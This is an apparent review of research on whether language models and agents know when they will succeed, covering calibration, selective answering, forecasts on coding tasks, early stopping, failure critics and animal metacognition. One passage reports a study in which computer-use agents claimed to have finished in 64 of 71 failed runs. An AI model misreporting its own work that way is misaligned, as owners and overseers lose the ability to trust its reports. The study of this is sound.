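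Even without forced attempts, Carbon's results are hard to explain by caution alone. If it skipped questions at random, its base skill would be 93%. Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy on the test, would reach only 78% even if it knew the answer to every question it skipped. If Carbon's base skill were also 78%, it would get about 53% of its skipped questions right, compared with 93% of those it attempted. So Carbon's choices almost certainly carry information, although we can't tell how much from the published scores. Much less is known about Fable 5.1's choices. It skips only 10% of the questions, so skipping can't have added more than 10 points to its selective accuracy.

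A model's score can rise while its choice of questions to answer seems to get worse. Decision models are cheap models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each one a probability. One test for them uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, with an added option to decline. In *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributes the new model's gain on this test to abstention. Snap 1.3 attempts 22% of the questions, down from 50% for the previous version, and its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%.

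Selective accuracy therefore fell from 18% to about 9%. If the older version had skipped more questions at random until it reached the new coverage, it would have answered about 4% of all questions correctly. The newer version gives about half as many wrong answers as the older one, but less than a quarter as many right ones. This doesn't prove that Snap 1.3 selects worse than chance, because the figures are rounded and the two versions may differ in what they know. But its higher score is not evidence of better selection.

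This score is more sophisticated than the AA-Omniscience index. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in November to reward calibrated confidence as well as correct answers. If p is the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer, and c is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question scores 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²). Artificial Analysis explains that this equals the average reward, over every threshold, from answering when p is above the threshold and passing the question on otherwise. The score therefore does not depend on a single skip rate.

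But the score still mixes several abilities. A model with a base skill of 40% scores 40 if it gives every answer a probability of 100%. It scores 58 if it gives every answer 40% instead, although this doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A perfect selector with the same base skill would score 70, so a model can get most of the possible improvement by using its average accuracy as the probability for every answer.

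### Four signals of confidence

A developer who wants a model to skip questions it would get wrong needs some signal of how likely each answer is to be correct. The main candidates are the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, the agreement between its repeated answers, and its judgment when asked to check its own answer.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, because a model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. One can add up their logarithms over the whole answer, or average them so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. One weakness of this signal is that some providers don't reveal the probabilities. Another is that each probability applies to a particular wording, so a model that is confident of a fact but could phrase it in five ways may give each phrasing a low probability.

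Any model can be prompted to state its confidence as a number, but the number tends to be high whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the models' stated confidence was typically above 80% either way. Their token probabilities were also generally high, but were above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

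On a nursing exam with 237 questions, GPT-4o got 71 wrong and gave 67 of those answers a confidence of 8 or more, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*. Skipping every question with a confidence below 8 would have prevented four of those 71 mistakes. The same rule would have prevented two of Gemini 2.0 Pro's 32 mistakes.

Newer models do better, but they still use few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Discrimination ranged from 0.74 for a small Qwen model to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Each model's three most common numbers made up more than 78% of its replies. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. As a result, an owner has only a few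 useful places to set the threshold.

Dai and Wang's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro seem inconsistent. The model stated 100 confidence on 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. If all the questions formed one pool, its discrimination could be at most about 0.57, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. Averaging over three datasets could explain the mismatch, but it would be unwise to rely on the 0.79. They also recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20 because it gave higher ratios of meta-d′ to d′. However, they compute d′ from correctness and confidence, the method that Cacioli abandoned because it pushes the ratio towards 1.

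A model's stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to its answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that telling a model to reply as a particular kind of person changed its confidence but not its accuracy. The paper proposes asking for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt, which reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions.

To measure agreement, a developer asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If nine of ten answers name the same author, the confidence is 0.9. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey, lists combining several chains of reasoning among the techniques that improve calibration. However, generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and agreement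 can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model has learned a popular myth and repeats it in all ten answers, the confidence is 1.0.

### When a model checks its own answer

In self-verification, the model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is correct. The confidence score is the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this score with two token-probability scores on five small open models. The models answered every question on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, which has the science questions mentioned earlier, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Questions were then counted as skipped if the confidence score fell below a threshold.

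Self-verification did best with Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Signal | Discrimination | Selective accuracy at 80% coverage | Selective accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average token score | 0.555 | 63% | 64% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total token score | 0.753 | 77% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 73% | 88% |
| TruthfulQA | Average token score | 0.593 | 56% | 61% |
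| TruthfulQA | Total token score | 0.742 | 63% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 61% | 65% |

On ARC-Challenge, the model's base skill was 60%, so choosing perfectly which half of the questions to answer would have added 40 points to its accuracy. Choosing by self-verification added 28. On TruthfulQA, the model's base skill was 53%, and self-verification added 12 of a possible 47 points.

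Part of the large gain on ARC-Challenge comes from a weak comparison. The average token score barely beat chance there, so almost any informative signal would have improved on it. Self-verification still raised discrimination by a useful 0.13 over the total token score, but the total score had higher selective accuracy at 80% coverage. The two token scores can pick different answers to the same question, and Phalod applied self-verification only to the answers picked by the average score. The total score evidently picked more right answers to begin with, which outweighed its weaker discrimination.

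On TruthfulQA, the total token score was better on both counts. Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. That is plausible, because a model that treats a myth as true when it answers will probably still treat it as true when it checks. But the two tests also differ in other ways, and Phalod presents the explanation only as an interpretation.

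Some of the other models did much worse. TinyLlama's discrimination on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 with the average token score to 0.363 with self-verification, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about the same size as Qwen-7B, but its self-verification was no better than chance on either test. Rewording the check raised the smaller Qwen model's discrimination on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. All five models are far weaker than the current leaders, so the exact figures probably won't apply to them. An owner who wants to use self-verification should test it on the kind of question the model will face and compare it with the total token score, which needs no second prompt.

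### People and models before and after a task

People also misjudge what they know, so it helps to compare them with models on the same task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people and chatbots gave their confidence in each answer. In three of the studies, they also estimated their total number of correct answers, once before the main round and again after it. The table gives the average results for two of these three studies: a game of guessing what 20 rough sketches showed and a 22-question trivia quiz.

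| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivia | People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
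| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |

After the sketches, people moved their estimates slightly closer to the truth, while both models became more overconfident. Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had recognised 14. After the trivia quiz, the two Claude models improved their estimates and people did not. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations, which is true of the sketches but not of the quiz. In the last study, which asked about one university's grades, course ratings and shop prices, Haiku's estimates improved slightly, people's improved by a margin that could be chance, and the other three models' got worse.

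An estimate of the total doesn't identify which questions a model should skip, and the results for confidence in each answer follow a different pattern. Gemini's discrimination on the sketches was 0.74, close to people's 0.79, even though its estimate of its total was far off. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it got so few answers right. On the trivia quiz, Sonnet had the best discrimination at 0.65, while people scored 0.50, which is chance level. Haiku's estimate of its total improved after the quiz and was fairly accurate, but its discrimination was only 0.48, so its confidence didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

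## Can agents tell which tasks they will complete, and do they act on it?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on whether models can predict their success on programming tasks.

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python problems. The researchers showed a model each problem and asked it to estimate, without solving the problem, how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. In a separate run, the model had to attempt every problem, so the researchers also knew how it did on the ones it expected to fail.

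All the models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their success rate, but most had a discrimination above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to rank problems better. Most Claude models still had lower discrimination than several Llama and GPT models.

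Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero in this experiment and the next, so the models could not reason before giving a forecast. A reasoning model writes a hidden chain of thought before it replies, and on a short problem it could work out the whole solution there. It would then be judging finished work instead of predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe models that could not use one of their main abilities.

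### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment tested whether models act on their forecasts. A model received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. If the model accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. It could see the whole history when it considered the next offer. It had instructions to maximise profit and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

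The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the set slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts at every position were solvable, whatever had come before. A model would break even by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, and would average 50 cents per contract by accepting only the solvable ones.

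GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the right share. Its profit rose, although its discrimination did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in discrimination. Even after nine contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

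A model can earn more without getting better at ranking tasks. Suppose it receives 100 contracts and rates its confidence in each at one of only two levels.

| Stated confidence | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 20 |
| 70% | 20 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts all 100 contracts and breaks even. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts only the contracts in the first row, earning $30 and losing $20 for a net profit of $10. Its discrimination is 0.6 at both thresholds. A model that accepts every contract doesn't use its ranking, and the profitable models gained mainly because they stopped accepting everything.

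But the model in the example would still break even on average if it dropped half of its contracts at random, so accepting fewer contracts isn't enough to raise its profit. In this game, the average profit per contract offered is exactly twice the covariance between attempting and succeeding, the measure of selection introduced earlier. The rise in profit therefore means that the models' yes-or-no choices became more informative, even though their stated confidence ranked the problems about as well as before.

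The game probably makes the models look better than they are, because it leaves out the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed. Accurate self-assessment matters most on problems like these, and real work would include them.

### Sensible decisions based on inflated forecasts

A model could state a probability and then ignore it when deciding whether to accept a contract. To check for this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much profit the model had made so far. In each group, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

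The thresholds also show how much a model dislikes losses. Let w be its profit so far, u(w) the value it puts on that profit, and p its threshold. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally good, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

If p is 0.8, losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse. Each also preferred more profit to less, as a rational decision-maker would, but this adds little evidence because any threshold between 0 and 1 implies it. The match between thresholds and decisions is better evidence, though it is weak for a model that accepts almost everything, since a very low threshold would fit its decisions automatically.

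The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their forecasts, and that the forecasts were the problem. With accurate probabilities and equal stakes, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.5. If a model states 80% for contracts it completes half the time, the right threshold for its stated probability is about 0.8. Risk aversion can therefore compensate for overconfidence, which helps explain how Sonnet 3.5 accepted the right number of contracts while its forecasts stayed too high. The two errors may not cancel at other stakes.

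### Forecasts before, during and after a long job

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs that an agent has to fix over many steps. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. These tasks are too long to finish in hidden reasoning, so the experiment could include reasoning models. It tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models.

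Most of the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each job, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked the jobs significantly more accurately after finishing them than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

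The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing the jobs they would complete from the jobs they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the jobs they would complete, but later it also rose gradually on the jobs they would fail. Several of the models ranked the jobs much better again after the researchers asked them to reflect on the repair they had submitted.

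Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 harder tasks, chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success. A copy estimating before the work could read the code but not run or change it. A copy estimating afterwards could also see the proposed repair. The table gives average estimates and, where the paper reports them, 95% intervals for discrimination.

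| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

These forecasts would be a poor guide to which tasks to accept. With equal stakes, Gemini would attempt practically everything, completing 22 tasks and failing 78. The forecasts may also rank tasks no better than chance, because the lower end of every interval in the table is 0.5 or less. A hundred tasks with 22 to 35 successes are too few to show whether the ranking is better than chance.

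All three models ranked the jobs slightly better before seeing the repair than after, but the differences in discrimination were only 0.02 to 0.09, well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues reasonably suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. On one job, the copy that estimated before the work put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a browser setting and had nowhere to look it up. The copy that saw the finished repair put the chance at 82%, but the repair failed.

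### Doubt that did not track failure

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates at three points during the work. Confidence usually fell. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell about as much on jobs that succeeded as on jobs that failed, so a drop would give an owner little warning of failure. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures.

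Claude's discrimination had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52 by the halfway point. Its estimates looked fairly well calibrated then, averaging 37% against a true success rate of 27%, but only because the average was falling and happened to be near the true rate. Gemini's discrimination improved from 0.49 to 0.64, although this result is based on only 22 successes.

When asked to look for bugs in the finished repair before estimating its chance of success, the models lowered their average estimates by 13 to 15 points. This brought all three closer to the truth. A model may have lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which improves calibration when most jobs fail but doesn't change how it ranks the jobs. Or it might have lowered its estimates more for failed jobs, which would suggest that looking for bugs helped it identify failures. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared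 the drop on successful jobs with the drop on failed ones.

| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | Discrimination, ordinary review | Discrimination, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT lowered its estimates for successes and failures alike. Ordinary recalibration, which maps stated probabilities onto actual success rates, reduced GPT's average calibration error to 0.01, while the bug hunt left it at 0.30. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on the failures, which suggests their estimates became better at separating failures from successes, but either model's difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

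### Newer models

Barkan and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and Kaddour and colleagues published their results in February 2026. No published study appears to have offered models from the second half of 2026 jobs to accept or decline and then checked the jobs they declined. The closest recent work covers only how well models estimate their own performance.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open models to forecast their chance of success on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. The models saw only the task description. Each then attempted every task 32 times, which measures its real chance of success much better than a single run. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The other two, both small, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and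 the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier set, at 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and result, so lower is better. But GLM-5.2 completes about 73% of those tasks, and a forecast of 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20. By this measure, a developer who knew only the model's success rate on the set could have matched its forecasts.

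*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their running time, also compares the scores that coding agents gave their own programs with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their programs by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave scores in the mid-90s to programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

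So not all current models are overconfident. However, Opus 5 was marking finished work, and a low average doesn't show whether it can tell good programs from bad ones. If it rated its chances just as low before starting, it might turn down jobs it could do.

### Quitting part-way

An agent that accepts the wrong task can still limit the damage by stopping early, but agents seldom do this on their own. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for the user, reports 71 failed runs, and the agent did not give up and say so in any of them. It claimed to have finished in 64 runs, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one.

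The stopping rule from Davidov and colleagues, described earlier, ends an attempt when the estimated chance of success falls below the value of the fallback. If handing a problem to a person is worth 0.3 of a correct answer, the model stops once that estimate drops below 30%. The estimate comes from a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input after every token. To train it, the researchers generated complete solutions and labelled every point in each solution by whether the final answer was correct. With enough of these labels, the probe learns to estimate how often solutions that have reached a similar point end in a correct answer.

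They tested the rule on two small models and two sets of mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3-mini normally solved 16%. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided from the prompt alone or at a fixed point in the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B normally solved 43%. At the same stopping rate, 91% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

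The rule behind these gains also discards correct solutions. If Phi-3 finishes a tenth of the problems and gets 64% of those right, it solves 6.4% of the whole set, which means the rule has lost about 60% of the solutions that would have been correct. This is worthwhile only if wrong answers are harmful or the fallback is good.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether they could answer each question, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. This often did no better than letting the model answer every question. For these small, older models, the activations apparently held information about success that the "yes" probabilities didn't reflect.

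A run that is going badly can also recover, and a rule that stops at the first low estimate prevents this. Davidov and colleagues' proof that the rule does at least as well as waiting until a fixed point in the run therefore includes a correction for runs that would have recovered by then. The correction disappears if recovery is impossible, which is a more natural assumption for a proof with an early mistake than for a search that can start again.

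When agents do research on the web, their stated confidence predicts success much better at the end of a run than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step while they searched for obscure facts and answered expert questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average discrimination of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested averaged above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Agents also changed direction often. On one set of search questions, they explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last change and became more informative afterwards.

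The discrimination of 0.85 is far better than what reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study achieved on finished code, but the tasks were very different, and a short factual answer may be easier to judge than a repair across several files. The comparison reverses during the work. Li and colleagues found a discrimination between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point of terminal tasks, where early steps leave lasting changes and agents switch approach less often.

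For web research, at least, it seems better to let an agent finish than to interrupt it when its confidence is low. Li and colleagues tested both approaches. One interrupted the agent during the run and made it rethink, and the other let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models they tried, on all three benchmarks.

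Physical tasks add another difficulty, because an agent may not know how much of the task it has completed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which actions sometimes failed or objects moved. As the models worked, their forecasts of the final result improved, but they increasingly overestimated what they had already achieved. They also often failed to notice when a completed step had come undone.

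### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Even an accurate warning can make an agent perform worse if the system acts on it badly. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. The critic had a discrimination of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

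On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and at best 38.5% with it. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points, and no version of the method did better than running the agent without the critic. The method did help on ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agents failed most tasks even without the critic. There, the warnings raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

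The difference depends on how many runs an intervention rescues and how many it ruins. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without it, r the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time. For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, the same values of r and d would mean a loss of about 29 points.

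Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have added 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, compared with 7 to 11 from running each task twice and always picking the better result. The Qwen agent succeeded on 57% of tasks without interventions, 51% with interventions triggered by the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it.

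A critic's discrimination can also be high largely because it recognizes which tasks are harder, not which runs are failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A score that only reflects which task is harder has a discrimination of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 among the ten runs of either task. Such a score might help an owner decide whether to start a task, but not which attempt to stop.

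In the larger collections, more than 99.9% of the success-failure pairs behind the usual discrimination figure compared different tasks or different models. In comparisons limited to runs of the same task by the same model, early warning systems scored between 0.50 and 0.55. When recorded runs from one benchmark were replayed under a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early began to help only when this same-task, same-model score reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Stronger agents were also harder to predict: among 17 models, the figure was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Training an agent on its own results may not solve this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that such training helped mainly with recognising which tasks would fail.

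The same problem affects retries. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified. A score based only on how often other models failed each task had a discrimination of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors that read the agent's first 20 steps. Those predictors added nothing measurable once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and which model was used.

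Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine out of ten failures will be on hard jobs, where a retry works only 10% of the time. The rest will be on easy jobs, where a retry works 90% of the time. An alarm that mostly detects hard jobs therefore triggers retries where they are least likely to work.

Information about difficulty is much more useful before the work begins. In one replay by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent had a budget of two million tokens for a set of 500 tasks. It solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn. When the system instead favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success relative to the tokens they would use, the agent solved 162, close to the 173 it would have solved with every success rate known in advance. On a second model, adding an early-stopping monitor to this method didn't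 improve the result. However, the system chose the tasks, not the agent, and it started from another model's results on the same tasks and already had their average token use. Nobody has that information about a new task.

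## Does the choice reveal more than the look of the task?

A model that turns down long questions full of symbols will probably avoid many that it would have failed, so its choices would do well in a forced-attempt test. But anyone can see these features. If the model relies only on them, an owner who has looked at the question learns nothing more from the model's choice.

Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions, 50 that look easy and 50 that look hard. Each system chooses to attempt 40 of the easy-looking questions and 10 of the hard-looking ones, and a tester then makes it attempt the rest.

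| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, of the 40 easy-looking questions attempted | 32 | 36 |
| Completed, of the 10 easy-looking questions first declined | 8 | 4 |
| Completed, of the 10 hard-looking questions attempted | 2 | 6 |
| Completed, of the 40 hard-looking questions first declined | 8 | 4 |
| Success rate on all attempted questions | 68% | 84% |
| Success rate on all declined questions | 32% | 16% |

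Both systems do much better on the questions they chose. But the first completes 80% of the easy-looking questions and 20% of the hard-looking ones whether it chose them or not, so an owner could predict its results equally well from how hard each question looks. The second completes 90% of the easy-looking questions it chose and 40% of those it didn't. For the hard-looking questions, the figures are 60% and 10%. So its choice adds information beyond how hard a question looks.

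A partial correlation measures how much the choice adds. It is the correlation left between two things after accounting for a third. Let x be the correlation between attempting and succeeding, y the correlation between attempting and looking easy, and z the correlation between looking easy and succeeding. Then

partial correlation = (x − yz) / √((1 − y²)(1 − z²)).

For both systems, y and z are 0.6. The first system has x = 0.36, which equals yz, so its partial correlation is zero. The second has x = 0.68, which gives a partial correlation of 0.5.

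The answer depends on how well the researcher has measured visible difficulty. If the only control is the length of the question, a system gets credit for detecting that the topic is obscure, which a careful reader would also notice. Another model's forecast is usually a stricter control than a list of features. Discrimination and the type 2 measures described earlier can't show whether the choice reveals more than visible difficulty, because they measure how informative confidence is, not where the information came from.

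### Opt-out tests on animals

Psychologists have faced this problem since the 1990s in their work on metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. An animal can't report how sure it is, but it can learn to decline a test. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) distinguishes public explanations for such choices from private ones. A psychologist's friend can judge about as well as she can whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. But she can judge better than her friend whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, because she can search her memory.

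In the first of these animal studies, from 1995, a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easy trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes. But it may have learned that tones in this range rarely brought a reward. It may also have learned to press the third paddle whenever it hesitated. Or it may have pressed that paddle by default when it had no strong urge to press either of the others. Hampton calls this last explanation response competition.

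An experiment Hampton published in 2001 makes these explanations much less likely. A monkey saw an image and had to recognise it after a delay. On some trials, the monkey could accept or decline the test before it appeared. A correct answer earned a favoured reward, while declining earned a less desirable reward for certain. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the forced ones, which is the gain of selective accuracy over base skill described earlier.

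The images changed every day, so the monkeys could not have learned to avoid particular ones. They also chose before seeing the test, so hesitation over it could not have guided them. When the experimenter showed no image to remember, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Hampton tentatively considers introspection the most likely explanation. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) reports the same advantage for chosen tests when monkeys had to remember the order of images.

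Monkeys gain more accuracy from choosing whether to take a test when they can see it first, according to Hampton (2019). That makes sense if the test contains clues to its difficulty beyond what the monkey can tell about its memory. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking. They add that people may also rely on outside cues when judging what they know, so an animal that uses such cues may still be monitoring itself.

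### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test to language models. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. The model never has to rate its confidence. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, Ackerman's first report on the project, explains that a model asked for a rating might predict which one usually follows such a request, without using any signal of its own confidence.

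Each of 17 models first answered every question on its own, which serves as the forced attempt. Two of the four question sets were 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, a difficult graduate-level test, and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. For the other two, Ackerman turned the science questions into short-answer questions and the factual ones into multiple choice, which made it possible to separate the effects of subject and format.

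Before the game, the model saw 50 sample questions with its own answers. It wasn't told which of its answers were right, but it was told which questions the teammate had got right, so it could estimate how good the teammate was. It then had to decide whether to answer each new question or delegate it.

To account for visible difficulty, Ackerman controlled for each question's length and share of non-alphabetic characters. Ackerman also controlled for the subject and human-rated difficulty of the science questions, and for the topic and answer type of the factual questions. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

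After these controls, many models' choices still predicted whether they had answered correctly at the start. But the highest partial correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, and few models had a clear result on all four sets. As a rough guide, if a system has a base skill of 50% and attempts half the questions, a correlation of 0.3 means that it would get 65% of the attempted questions right and 35% of the others. Newer models generally did better. All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, so today's models may do better still.

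The models' choices followed their uncertainty more closely than their success. Ackerman measured uncertainty as the entropy of a model's probabilities for the four options, which is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if all four are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is good evidence that the models used some internal signal, since the controls covered the obvious features of the question. It is less useful to an owner, who needs to know whether the model will succeed. The token probabilities had a discrimination of only 0.5 to 0.75, so a model that followed them perfectly would still often choose badly.

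The figure of 0.3 could be too low, because the first answer was an imperfect record of what models could do. On the questions they chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given at the start. The figure could also be too high, because the controls may have missed some visible signs of difficulty. Ackerman also acknowledges, in a 2026 conference poster on the study, that models may have learned during training which kinds of question they are good at.

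Response competition could affect models too, because the word for "delegate" competes with the possible answers for probability. If no answer has a high probability, the model may delegate without assessing its confidence. Ackerman therefore tested selected models in a version where they first output only a decision, then saw the question again if they chose to answer. The relationship with entropy weakened but generally remained.

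### Misread cues and reluctance to delegate

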